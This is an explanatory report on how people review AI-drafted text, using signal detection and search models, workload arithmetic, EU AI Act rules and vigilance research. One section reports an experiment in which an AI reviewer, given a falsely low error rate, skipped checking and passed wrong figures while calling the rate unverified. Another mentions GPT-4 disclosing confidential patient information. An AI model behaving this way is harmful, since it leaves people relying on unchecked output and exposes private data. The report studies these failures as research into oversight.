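# How people review AI-generated text, and how length and volume affect what they miss

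## What reviewers of machine-generated text look for, and how their success is measured

In human review of machine-generated text, a person reads what an AI system has written and can correct or stop it before it reaches its audience. For example, a patient might write to her doctor through a hospital's online portal to ask whether she should stop taking a tablet that makes her dizzy. Before the doctor opens the message, a large language model (software that produces text by predicting likely next words) drafts a reply. The doctor reads the draft, changes it or leaves it as it is, and sends it under her own name. Newspapers, companies and public agencies use a similar process for articles, reports and public notices.

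*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published between 2023 and 2025. Most used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, which hospitals ran mainly in the inbox of the Epic electronic health record, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. When reviewing a draft, clinicians have to find anything they would not want to send.

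*Unintended content* is anything in the text, or missing from it, that the person responsible would not have released knowingly, and an *error* is one instance of it. Unintended content can be true. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4 by Tse and colleagues on portal messages of patients aged 12 to 17, whose parents or other proxies sometimes write from the same account. In fewer than 1% of cases, GPT-4 disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. No paediatrician would send such a disclosure, even if it were true. In this report, a *reviewer* is a person, and an AI system that does the same job is called an *AI reviewer*.

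### What brings an error to light

Researchers have many terms for the errors language models make. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) collects many of them: contradictions of the source material, additions that no source supports, invented or misattributed references, invalid reasoning, and speculation in a tone of certainty. These categories mostly describe how the output relates to its inputs or to the facts. Because a reviewer starts with only the text, sorting errors by what would expose them is more useful for studying review.

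Some errors are *visible on the page*, meaning that a reader can find them without consulting another document. They include leftover chatbot wording, such as an offer at the end of a letter to a patient to make the text shorter or friendlier. They also include conclusions that do not follow from the sentences before them, and contradictions, such as a dose of one tablet a day in the second paragraph and two in the fifth. Contradictions are harder to spot when many pages separate the two statements, because the reader has to remember the first when she reaches the second.

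Other errors are *visible only against a source*. A wrong laboratory value looks like a right one, and an invented article has an author, a journal and a year, like a real one. To catch either, the reviewer must check the patient's record or look up the article, unless they already know the answer. Expertise therefore makes these errors easier to find. A cardiologist may notice an impossible dose at once because she knows the drug's usual doses, while an assistant without that knowledge would have to look them up.

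Reviewers must also work out what to compare a passage with. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded review systems, Naito (2026) calls this step triage. The reviewer decides whether a statement is a factual report, an inference, an opinion, a narrative or a calculation, since each has its own standard. Statements in the same paragraph, written in the same even tone, can need different checks. For example, a reviewer must check "Your potassium was normal in March" against the record, but judge whether "The dizziness is probably from the new tablet" is a plausible inference.

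The last kind of error is omission. A reply to a dizzy patient may get every fact right but leave out the instruction to call an ambulance if the dizziness comes with chest pain. Checking each sentence against the record will not reveal the omission, because every sentence is correct. The reviewer has to compare the draft with an idea of what a complete reply would contain, which may come from the patient's question, a checklist or her own training. TechTarget reported that researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, thought clinicians were needed to add instructions for patients that the drafts lacked.

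An error can move from one kind to another. Reviewers can spot a wrong total on the page if the report also prints the figures being added, and they can spot an omitted warning by checking against a source if the house style lists the compulsory warnings. Oliveira and colleagues found that their evaluators often failed to distinguish between correctness, relevance, consistency and groundedness (whether the material supports a statement). That is a reason to be wary of studies that ask reviewers to rate a text's overall quality, and to prefer those that count how many identifiable errors the reviewers found.

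### Counting what reviewers catch

Researchers mostly use four quantities in such counts. The *detection rate* is the share of the text's errors that reviewers find. A *false alarm* is sound text that a reviewer marks as wrong. An *escaped error* is one that is still in the text after review. *Error prevalence* is how often errors occur in the text before review, which researchers count per draft or per 1,000 words.

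Suppose a clinic's model produces 1,000 drafts, of which 50 contain one error each. Reviewers flag 60% of the faulty drafts and 4% of the sound ones. They catch 30 errors, miss 20, and wrongly flag 38 of the 950 sound drafts, so more than half of their 68 flags are false alarms. A manager who looks only at the flags might conclude that the reviewers are too fussy, because the flags don't show the 20 errors that reach patients.

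The 60% detection rate means little without the 4% false-alarm rate. A person who flagged 60% of the drafts at random, without reading any, would on average also catch 30 of the 50 faulty ones, but would wrongly flag 570 sound ones. The real reviewers flag faulty drafts far more often than sound ones. This ability to tell the two apart is separate from how readily a reviewer calls a draft faulty. A reviewer who fears complaints about delay may let doubtful passages go, but if she learns that a mistake last week harmed a patient, she may flag everything that looks slightly odd. She would then catch more faulty drafts and raise more false alarms without getting any better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones.

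Signal detection theory, the part of psychology that deals with judgments of this sort, puts numbers on the distinction. In its simplest version the ability to discriminate is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For the clinic's reviewers that gives 0.25 − (−1.75), or about 2.0. A more suspicious reviewer with the same d′ could detect 84% of the faulty drafts at the price of false alarms on 16% of the sound ones. The table sets her beside the original reviewers, and then gives the original reviewers drafts in which errors are much rarer or much more common.

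| Per 1,000 drafts | Faulty drafts | Caught | Escaped | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers (60%, 4%) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 38 | 56% |
| More suspicious reviewer (84%, 16%) | 50 | 42 | 8 | 152 | 78% |
| Original reviewers, rare errors | 5 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 93% |
| Original reviewers, common errors | 450 | 270 | 180 | 22 | 8% |

The high prevalence in the last row is plausible. Oliveira and colleagues cite work by Fletcher and Verckist (2025) in which 45% of AI-generated responses had at least one significant problem. With errors that common, nearly every flag is justified, but 180 faulty drafts still get through. When only five drafts in 1,000 are faulty, more than nine in ten flags are wrong, even though the reviewers are just as good. These calculations assume that people review the same way when errors become rare, which would need to be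 tested by experiment.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the erroneous drafts of replies to patients. This suggests that 60% is not a typical value either.

An organisation has difficulty measuring its own detection rate because it sees only the errors its reviewers caught. In Naito's notation, if V items arrive in a period, each with probability p of containing an error, and reviewers detect a share d, then they catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). For the clinic, these numbers are 30 and 20. If detection fell by half, to 30%, the log would show only 15 errors and the model would appear to have improved, although the number of missed errors had risen to 35. *Silent approval*, a recorded approval with no comment or correction, is also ambiguous, since a reviewer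 leaves the same record after reading a sound draft carefully as after approving a faulty one carelessly. Many experimenters therefore use *planted errors*, which they insert themselves so that they know how many there were to find. However, these may be easier or harder to see than the errors a model makes.

### Guessing who wrote it

Judging whether a machine wrote a text is a separate task from reviewing it, and results on the first do not transfer to the second. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a test by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals evaluated 20 replies to patients, ten from GPT-3.5 and ten from doctors. They correctly identified the model's replies 73% of the time and the doctors' replies 50% of the time. If the participants had only two answers to choose from, they also attributed half of the doctors' replies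 to the machine, so part of their success with the model's replies came from a tendency to answer "machine".

Better guesses about authorship would not have helped participants much in finding errors either. The study found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the model's replies and the doctors', so a participant who correctly identified the author of all 20 messages would still have had to check the facts in each. The doctor in the portal example already knows that a model wrote the draft, but she still needs to find out whether it is right.

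### Length and volume

*Length* is the amount of text in one document, and *volume* is the number of documents one reviewer must handle in a given time. A lawyer reviewing a single 200-page contract has a length problem. Primary care doctors have a volume problem. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* puts their typical load at about 150 inbox messages a day, handled in an hour and a half, or about 36 seconds each. Length and volume can also grow together. According to the scoping review of portal messaging, the models' drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote, so a clinic that adopts them gives its doctors more to read per message even if patients write no more often.

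Naito combines the two by proposing that careful review is possible only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items in a period, L is the reviewer time one item needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. L is measured in time rather than pages, though length is one of the things that increase it. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and a ten-page specification to one with fifty claims, a 120-page specification and eighty cited references. An office that counts applications would count each as one, though the second takes longer to review. Naito offers the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. It helps keep the quantities distinct, but it is not evidence that reviewers fail at any particular load.

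Reviewers miss more errors in longer documents even if they never tire. At one error per 1,000 words, a 30,000-word report contains 30 errors on average, and a reviewer who detects 60% of them misses 12. In a 300-word letter from the same model, the same reviewer misses an average of 0.12 errors. The report is more likely to embarrass its publisher, but the reviewer has done equally well on both. Showing that length harms review therefore requires evidence that the detection rate falls as documents get longer.

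It could fall for two reasons. Reviewers may spend less time on each page when there is more to read. If the doctor had 300 messages instead of 150 and still spent an hour and a half on them, she would have 18 seconds for each. Or reviewers may find less even with the same time per page, because their attention flags or because page 90 contradicts a statement on page 4. Extra staff or hours would solve the first problem but might do little for the second. Researchers can't tell the two apart if they record only how many errors people missed and not how long they spent.

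### Review in the EU AI Act

How well people review also has legal consequences, most explicitly in the European Union. One provision of the EU's AI Act attaches duties to human oversight, and another attaches a privilege to human review. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation, but the comparison in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to the wording of either provision.

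Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them, among other things, remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The Act calls this automation bias, the term psychologists use for accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The article sets no level of performance for the overseer, whereas Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those tied to regulated products under Annex I.

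Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses an AI system professionally to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The Omnibus gave some providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate rule on machine-readable marks, but that grace period does not apply to the disclosure rule.

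The European Commission (2026) has published guidelines with a first interpretation of what counts as review. A person with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. A spelling check or cursory approval is not enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after sign-off. Breaches of the transparency rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

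The guidelines don't require reviewers to catch a set share of errors. Based on the wording, an editor who makes a serious effort to check the facts would seem to qualify even if several errors slip through, but approving an article at a glance would not seem to be enough, even if the article is flawless. The doctor's reply to her patient is outside Article 50(4) because the Commission does not regard private correspondence for professional purposes as published text.

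## Models of why longer documents and heavier workloads let more errors through

Even a tireless reviewer misses more errors in a longer text, so long texts are seldom error-free after review. Suppose an AI model makes an average of one error per 1,000 words, at random places, and a reviewer finds 70% of them. She leaves an average of 0.3 errors per 1,000 words. A 500-word text then has 0.15 errors left on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−0.15), or about 86%. A 20,000-word text has six left on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−6), or about 0.25%.

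Even when the reviewer finds 90% of errors, the long text is clean only 14% of the time, compared with 95% for the short one. The reviewer would have to find 99.25% of the long text's errors for it to be clean as often as the short one was at a detection rate of 70%. These figures assume that errors occur independently. If errors cluster, for instance because the model misread one source and repeated the mistake throughout, more documents will be clean, but the faulty ones will contain more errors.

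Reviewing more documents also lets more errors through. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives the hypothetical example of an agency that reviews 1,000 drug applications a year and wrongly approves a harmful drug in 0.1% of them, or one a year. AI then helps companies submit 100,000 applications a year. Better screening cuts the error rate to 0.01%, but the agency now approves ten harmful drugs a year. Naito argues that in such fields society tolerates a certain number of disasters rather than a certain rate. One could reply that a hundred times as many applications would probably also bring many more useful drugs.

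In these examples, reviewers always find the same share of the errors. Explaining why that share might fall requires a model of how detection depends on time.

### Reviewing as a search

Search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost or hidden objects, offers such a model. *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a review of rescue teams' search methods, traces the field to B. O. Koopman's work for the US Navy during the Second World War, which aimed mainly to find enemy submarines. Koopman's 1946 report contains a "random search formula" for a searcher who moves along short, randomly placed tracks, crossing some ground twice and missing other ground. The chance of finding the object depends on how much effort the searcher puts into each unit of area.

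The formula carries over to a draft with one error in it and a reviewer who looks steadily without knowing where the error is. As long as she has not found it, her chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same. Her chance of having found it after t minutes is then

s(t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ),

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the mean time needed to find the error. After κ minutes she has a 63% chance of having found it, after twice that time 86%, and after three times 95%. Each minute brings less than the one before.

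A longer document increases κ, the mean time to find an error. If a searcher covers twice the area with the same effort, the effort per unit of area halves and the mean time to find the object doubles. Suppose κ is five minutes for a one-page draft, 25 for five pages and 100 for twenty, and the reviewer has ten minutes whatever the length. The third column of the table gives her detection rate.

| Pages | Minutes per page | Random search | Perfect sweep |
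|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 86% | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

The last column describes a more orderly reviewer, who starts at the top, spends five minutes on each page, and finds everything on the pages she reaches and nothing after that. Koopman thought that all real searches lie between these two extremes. The reviewer's method matters most for the shortest text, while for twenty pages she has so little time that it makes almost no difference. Both columns are illustrations, since the five minutes are an assumption. Both also rest on the assumption that she would recognise the error if she looked at it, but she may not if it can be seen only by comparing the text with a source.

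Heavier workloads change t instead. For example, a reviewer might have 480 minutes a day to review one-page drafts, for which κ is again five minutes. One draft in ten contains an error, and she divides her time equally among the drafts.

| Drafts per day | Minutes each | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 91% | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 6 | 70% | 5.6 | 2.4 |
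| 120 | 4 | 55% | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| 240 | 2 | 33% | 7.9 | 16.1 |

When the reviewer goes from 40 drafts to 120, about fifteen times as many errors escape. She has three times as many drafts to review, and she misses errors at five times the rate, 45% instead of 9%. She also catches more errors each day than before, so a manager who sees only the corrections would conclude that she has become more productive.

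The fifteenfold increase depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With a perfect sweep at five minutes a page, the reviewer would catch every error in 40 drafts and 80% of the errors in 120, so 2.4 would escape instead of 5.4. People may also search differently when they are short of time. *Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search* (2005), a paper on modelling how observers find military targets, notes that the mean time to detect a target is shorter when the search has a time limit. If κ fell from five minutes to four under pressure, the reviewer with 120 drafts would find 63% of the errors. Part of the difference in detection times may be an artefact, though, because a time-limited search leaves out any detections that would have come after the deadline.

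### The same time per page

So far, detection has fallen only because the reviewer spent less time on each page. If she had 200 minutes for the twenty-page draft, or ten per page, the formula would put her detection rate back at 86%. The basic search model therefore explains only one of the two ways length could harm review. It doesn't explain why people might find a smaller share of the errors in a longer document when they spend the same time on each page.

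In one model, reviewers can find some errors only by comparing passages, and the number of comparisons grows faster than the amount of text. Naito points out that a patent examiner compares each claim with each cited reference, so the work grows with the product of the two numbers. Fifty claims and eighty references make 4,000 pairs, and doubling both makes 16,000. The work of checking a document for contradictions grows in a similar way, because a statement on any page can conflict with a statement on any other. Five pages form ten pairs, twenty pages form 190 and forty pages form 780.

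Suppose, again for illustration, that finding a contradiction takes an average of one minute per pair of pages in the text, and that the reviewer always has ten minutes per page. She finds 99% of the contradictions in a five-page text, 65% in a twenty-page text and 40% in a forty-page text, even though she never slows down, tires or skips anything. The calculation probably overstates the problem for a well-organised document, in which a reader knows where to look for the other mention of a dose or a date. It also applies only to contradictions, so a study that plants spelling mistakes or wrong sums could find no effect of length at a constant pace even if the model is right.

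Fatigue could be another reason. Psychologists have found that people become worse at detecting targets during long periods of watching (the vigilance decrement) and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). The formula includes neither effect, and it keeps the reviewer's ability the same in her eighth hour as in her first.

### How much checking is worth doing

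The calculations above take the reviewer's time as given, but reviewers often decide for themselves when to stop. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the exponential search law to model a worker who makes this decision rationally.

In Lijo's model, a draft contains one error with probability q and otherwise none. If the worker finds the error, she spends R minutes repairing it. If she misses it, someone spends c minutes dealing with the consequences, where c is larger than R. She chooses a checking time in advance to minimize the expected total of all these minutes.

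Consider whether she should add one more minute. It costs her one minute. It pays off only if the draft contains an error that she would otherwise still have missed, which has probability q × e^(−t/κ). In that case she has about a 1/κ chance of finding it in the extra minute, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The extra minute stops being worthwhile when

q × e^(−t/κ) = κ/(c − R).

Lijo calls the right-hand side q†. The left-hand side is the probability that the draft goes out with an error in it. If the drafts start out wrong more often than q†, a worker checks until that probability falls to q†. If they start out wrong less often, she should not check them at all.

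Lijo's example uses a κ of five minutes, ten minutes for a repair and 600 minutes for an escaped error, which makes q† about 0.85%. The worker should check each draft for about 18 minutes if 30% of the drafts are faulty, 12 minutes if 10% are, and about four minutes if 2% are. In all three cases, 0.85% of the drafts go out wrong. A better model saves her time but does not reduce the errors that reach readers, because she checks less as the drafts improve. Quality improves only when the model's error rate falls below q† and she stops checking.

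Other changes do reduce escaped errors. If the drafts came with links to the relevant lines of the source and κ fell to two and a half minutes, the threshold would halve to 0.42%. Higher stakes lower it too, but only if the reviewer feels them, and Lijo notes that the consequences of an escaped error often fall on someone else. If the reviewer in the example acted as though an escaped error wasted 60 minutes rather than 600, her threshold would be 10%, and she would see no reason to check drafts that were wrong one time in twelve. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a related conclusion with a model in which institutions judge workers by outcomes while the workers bear the burden of checking. In the model, some workers hand over too much to the AI and check too little even without psychological bias, and tiny differences in how well they can verify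 output lead to very different behaviour.

A worker who trusts the drafts too much lets even more errors through. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty but she believes only 1% are. She then checks each for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of drafts go out faulty instead of 0.85%. More generally, if she believes the error rate is m times lower than it is, and still does some checking, she lets through m times as many errors, and the total loss from checking time and errors rises by κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft. With m = 10 the loss rises by 33.5 minutes, although her time sheet records a saving of about 12. Overestimating the error rate tenfold adds less, about seven minutes per draft.

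### A well-informed reviewer and a long document

Lijo does not discuss length, but the model implies that if κ grows with the number of pages, so does q†. The table applies the same costs to drafts of three lengths. It assumes that 30% of the drafts contain an error and that the reviewer knows this rate.

| Pages | κ (minutes) | Best checking time (minutes) | Minutes per page | Detection rate | Drafts that go out wrong |
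|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 18 | 18 | 97% | 0.85% |
| 5 | 25 | 49 | 10 | 86% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 100 | 57 | 3 | 44% | 17% |

The reviewer spends longer on the twenty-page draft than on the single page, but far less on each page, and she misses more than half of the errors. This is because searching twenty pages for a single error that may not be there takes a lot of time relative to the harm the error would do, not because she is careless or mistaken about the model. If only 15% of the twenty-page drafts contained an error, she would do best not to check them.

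This result depends partly on the assumption that the harm from an escaped error is equivalent to 600 minutes, whatever the document's length. A wrong figure in an annual report may do far more damage than one in a letter. If the damage grew as fast as κ, the threshold would not change.

The model also assumes that a draft contains at most one error, which is reasonable for a short reply to a patient but implausible for a 20,000-word report. Suppose each page has 0.3 errors on average, the reviewer can find each error independently of the others, and each one that escapes is as bad as losing 600 minutes. The same reasoning about one more minute of review then gives a constant 18 minutes per page and a detection rate of 97% at any length. A twenty-page draft still goes out with 0.17 errors on average, as before, but the reviewer has to work for almost six hours instead of one. In the model,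 then, more errors escape from longer documents whether or not a draft can contain several, but reviewers find a smaller share of them only if a draft contains at most one.

Lijo tested some of the other assumptions by calculation. Replacing the exponential detection curve with either of two other shapes made the number of escaped errors vary with draft quality. If the worker stops as soon as she finds an error, instead of using all the time she had planned, slightly fewer errors escape from worse drafts (0.84% when 2% are faulty and 0.60% when 30% are). But the result on excessive trust held in all 12 comparisons. The over-trusting worker was at least as fast and let through at least as many errors, and Lijo proves that this is true for any detection curve, provided that people check less when they expect fewer errors.

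### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo also ran an experiment with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer instead of a person. It received short briefs drafted by another model. Each brief had nine financial figures from the quarterly filings of three companies, and some had one planted error. To check a figure, the reviewer had to call a tool that displayed one line of a company's accounts. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, and was worth it if more than 4.5% of the briefs had an error.

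When Lijo told the AI reviewer the true error rate, it checked more figures as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But the model predicts a gradual increase, whereas in 96% of the reviews the AI checked either every figure or none. At a stated error rate of 2%, it checked none in three quarters of the reviews. At 5% it checked every figure in about half of them, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them.

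In the test of excessive trust, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the AI reviewer that only 3% did. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. It let a wrong figure through in nine of the twelve faulty briefs (22.5% of all briefs), compared with none when it knew the true rate. It corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed the error, so the false reassurance affected how much it checked, not how well. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

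As Lijo says, the study is not direct evidence about how people review, and it covers only one model and one kind of task. The AI reviewer's instructions stated its costs, and it often worked out the comparison explicitly, whereas a doctor answering messages isn't told what each minute of her time is worth. The AI also doesn't get tired or bored. The study does show that the mechanism can work in practice, and it also matters to organisations that use an AI reviewer and tell it how reliable the drafts are.

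The experiment also tested the detection curve. With one, three and nine lookups, the AI reviewer caught 32%, 48% and 100% of the planted errors. An exponential curve fitted these results a little better than a straight line. However, nine lookups covered every figure, so the reviewer could complete the search, whereas under the exponential law a search is never complete. A complete check is realistic for a brief with nine numbers, but it is much less clear what one would be for a long report with arguments, omissions and paraphrased sources.

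### When there is more to review than people can read

In Lijo's model, the worker has no time limit. If 10% of drafts are faulty, she would want to spend about 12 minutes on each, which comes to 494 minutes for 40 drafts and 1,481 for 120. One reviewer can almost check 40 drafts in a day, but 120 would take three people. If the organisation employs only one, she has to stop checking each draft well before it makes sense to.

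*The Supervision Paradox* uses this shortage to make a general argument against relying on human review. Naito starts from three premises: the law holds people responsible for what AI systems produce, people can examine only a limited amount of text in a given time, and competition drives the amount of text beyond that limit. Once this happens, he argues, reviewers still sign off on documents and carry the blame for errors, but no longer examine what they approve. Because organisations respond only to the errors they notice, nothing slows the growth in the amount of text until a serious failure reveals many old errors at once.

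Naito adds that reviewers who read a great deal of AI-generated text may come to accept its regular style as normal, so that a subtle distortion no longer seems odd to them. In the search model, κ would then rise with exposure even if the reviewer had plenty of time. He draws this conclusion from theories of perception and offers no study that followed reviewers over time.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito assumes that the work to be reviewed grows by a fixed percentage each year while reviewing capacity grows by a fixed amount, so the work eventually exceeds capacity whatever the two rates are. For example, an office that has twice the capacity it needs, and adds 15% of its original capacity every year, would fall behind in a little under five years if its workload grew by 30% a year. At the same growth rate and with no further hiring, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortage by only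 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the workload postpones it much more, which is why Naito favours limits on how much people may submit.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the growth rates. Naito shows that the shortage never occurs if an organisation can expand its reviewing capacity by the same percentage as its workload, though he considers this unrealistic for trained human reviewers. His evidence that the workload grows so fast comes from places where anyone may submit, such as patent offices and scientific archives. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, but a jump in a single month doesn't establish a growth rate. Most organisations that review machine-written text are also in a different position. A newspaper or a company, for example, can limit how many drafts its own model produces. Naito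 accepts that his argument does not apply to a fixed medical staff using AI for diagnosis, because the institution controls the number of cases. A clinic that reviews drafted replies seems closer to that case than to a patent office.

Naito's condition shows when the workload exceeds capacity but not how many errors reviewers then miss, and his simulation leaves out any fall in detection under overload. The search law can be used to estimate that fall. If proper review takes 12 minutes and the reviewer has four, she still finds 55% of the errors in the earlier example, and with just over a minute she finds about 21%. Under this law, review gets steadily worse as time runs short, with no point at which it suddenly becomes worthless. Review could collapse abruptly if reviewers check either everything or nothing, as the AI reviewer did. Experiments are needed to determine which pattern describes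 people better.

Better tools also add capacity. A tool that displays the relevant line of a patient's record beside each statement in the draft reduces κ even if it sometimes picks the wrong line, because the reviewer can usually see whether the line is relevant. So Naito seems to go too far in objecting that if an AI system checks the drafts, a person who is accountable for the result must check the AI system's work as well. But a tool can halve the time per draft only once. By Naito's arithmetic, that gains the same 2.6 years as doubling the staff, which would not be enough if the workload kept growing at 30% a year.

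Reviewers can also spend more time on the drafts most likely to contain errors. Lijo summarises Koopman's solution for dividing a limited search among several places under the exponential law, which is to search only where the target is likely enough to be, and to leave every searched place with the same chance of still containing an undetected target. Suppose that 30 of the 120 drafts in the earlier example are about medication and contain nine of the twelve errors. The reviewer does best to spend about 12 minutes on each of these and just over a minute on each of the others. This reduces escaped errors from 5.4 a day to 3.1, with no extra time. The policy reduces escaped errors by the same proportion at lower volume, so tripling the number of drafts still multiplies them by fifteen. The reviewer must also know in advance which drafts are risky. If she is wrong, she will spend most of her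 day on sound drafts and too little time on the faulty ones.

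## Laboratory experiments on sustained attention, rare targets and trust in machines

The search formula assumes that a reviewer's ability does not depend on how long she has been working or how rare errors are. Psychologists have tested both assumptions since the 1940s, mostly on people watching displays, and neither holds up well in that setting. They have also studied how people's judgement changes when a machine offers them an answer. Few of these experiments used prose, so their relevance to text review depends on how closely reading resembles the laboratory tasks.

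### Losing alertness over time

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they had extensive training and strong reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In the clock test he published in 1948, participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface, one step per second, and had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements.

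*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written for a study of tank crews, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, occurs in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from roughly 70% to just over 50%.

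A half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's participants. A telephone call urging them to try harder, halfway through a two-hour session, also raised detection sharply. But telling them beforehand to be especially alert at certain times did not help.

The size of the loss is less certain than its existence. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that the loss was small when the signal did not move. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals to tired eyes. He also complained that most studies did not establish how often people could detect the signal before the watch began, and that participants had too little practice. None of the studies met his original standards, so he relaxed those standards to have any data.

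Psychologists still disagree about the cause. The most widely held view, according to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, is that watching is hard mental work and uses up attention faster than people can restore it. Others think monotonous tasks occupy people too little, so their minds wander. A third possibility is that people notice as much as before but become more reluctant to report it. In signal detection theory, d′ would stay the same while detections and false alarms fell.

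Two papers from 1963 disagreed about why people detect fewer targets over time. Broadbent and Gregory found only that people grew more reluctant to report targets, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less able to detect them. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 42 studies and found that ability had declined in most of the 138 conditions tested. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that participants in such tasks raise hardly any false alarms to begin with. If participants become more reluctant to report targets, their false alarms can barely fall, so the drop in detections looks like a loss of ability.

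Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words for names of four-legged animals. One group also saw names of animals without four legs, which tempted them into false alarms. Over time, participants became more reluctant to respond, but they remained just as good at telling these animals from the four-legged ones. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had overlooked much of the earlier research. McCarley and Yamani (2021) then found evidence of reduced ability, greater reluctance and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. When other researchers applied their method to a larger dataset, the evidence for reduced ability disappeared, but the evidence for lapses remained.

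The cause affects which remedy is likely to work. A break may help a reviewer whose mind has wandered, but one who has become too reluctant to send drafts back may need to be told how often the drafts are wrong.

The decrement is likely to be smaller in reading than in the clock test, because a wrong dose stays on the page while a skipped step on the clock is over in a moment. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain visible. A reviewer can also pause and reread a paragraph. The decrement tends to be larger when events come quickly. In the 1970s Parasuraman found that people's ability to detect signals fell only in tasks where events came more often than once every 2.5 seconds and they had to compare each event with a remembered standard. A 20-word sentence takes five seconds to read at 240 words a minute, and readers can slow down. But See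 and colleagues later found losses in a wider range of tasks, so a slow pace does not fully protect reviewers.

More complex tasks have produced conflicting results. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between six and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although participants missed many signals throughout. Jerison found a decline almost from the first signal when people watched three displays. Shalev compares the clock test to checking a long text for spelling mistakes but cites no experiment on reading.

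Vigilance tasks probably resemble a clinician approving a long queue of short messages, most of them fine, more than they resemble someone reviewing a single long report. If the loss of attention is complete after 35 minutes, a reviewer should be about as alert in her third hour as in her first, apart from ordinary tiredness. The vigilance decrement could therefore make her miss more errors on page 30 than on page 1, but it gives little reason to expect her to miss more on page 200 than on page 50. Only experiments with whole documents can show whether reviewers miss errors more often near the end.

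### Missing what is rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target in a task resembling baggage X-ray screening. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did, an increase known as the low-prevalence effect.

One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner, which reduces t, the time spent on each item in the search model. They may also want stronger evidence before they report a target, which can be reasonable. Suppose an odd phrase is ten times as common in faulty drafts as in sound ones. If half of all drafts are faulty, a draft that contains the phrase has a 91% chance of being faulty. If one in a hundred is faulty, the chance is 9%, and a reviewer might sensibly let the draft pass.

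Most of the evidence suggests that when targets are rare, people become readier to answer "nothing there" rather than less able to see the target. In follow-up experiments in 2007, Wolfe's group found that false alarms also fell when targets were rare, and that d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, hardly changed. Baddeley and Colquhoun had seen a similar pattern in 1969, when they showed people rows of six discs in which one disc was sometimes slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When these rows were more common, people reported more of them and also raised more false alarms.

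The low-prevalence effect may also account for part of the vigilance decrement. Craig analysed 30 vigilance studies in 1978 and concluded that participants start out expecting more signals than they get, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. In Mackworth's test, only 1% of the movements were signals, so his participants had to lower their expectations a lot.

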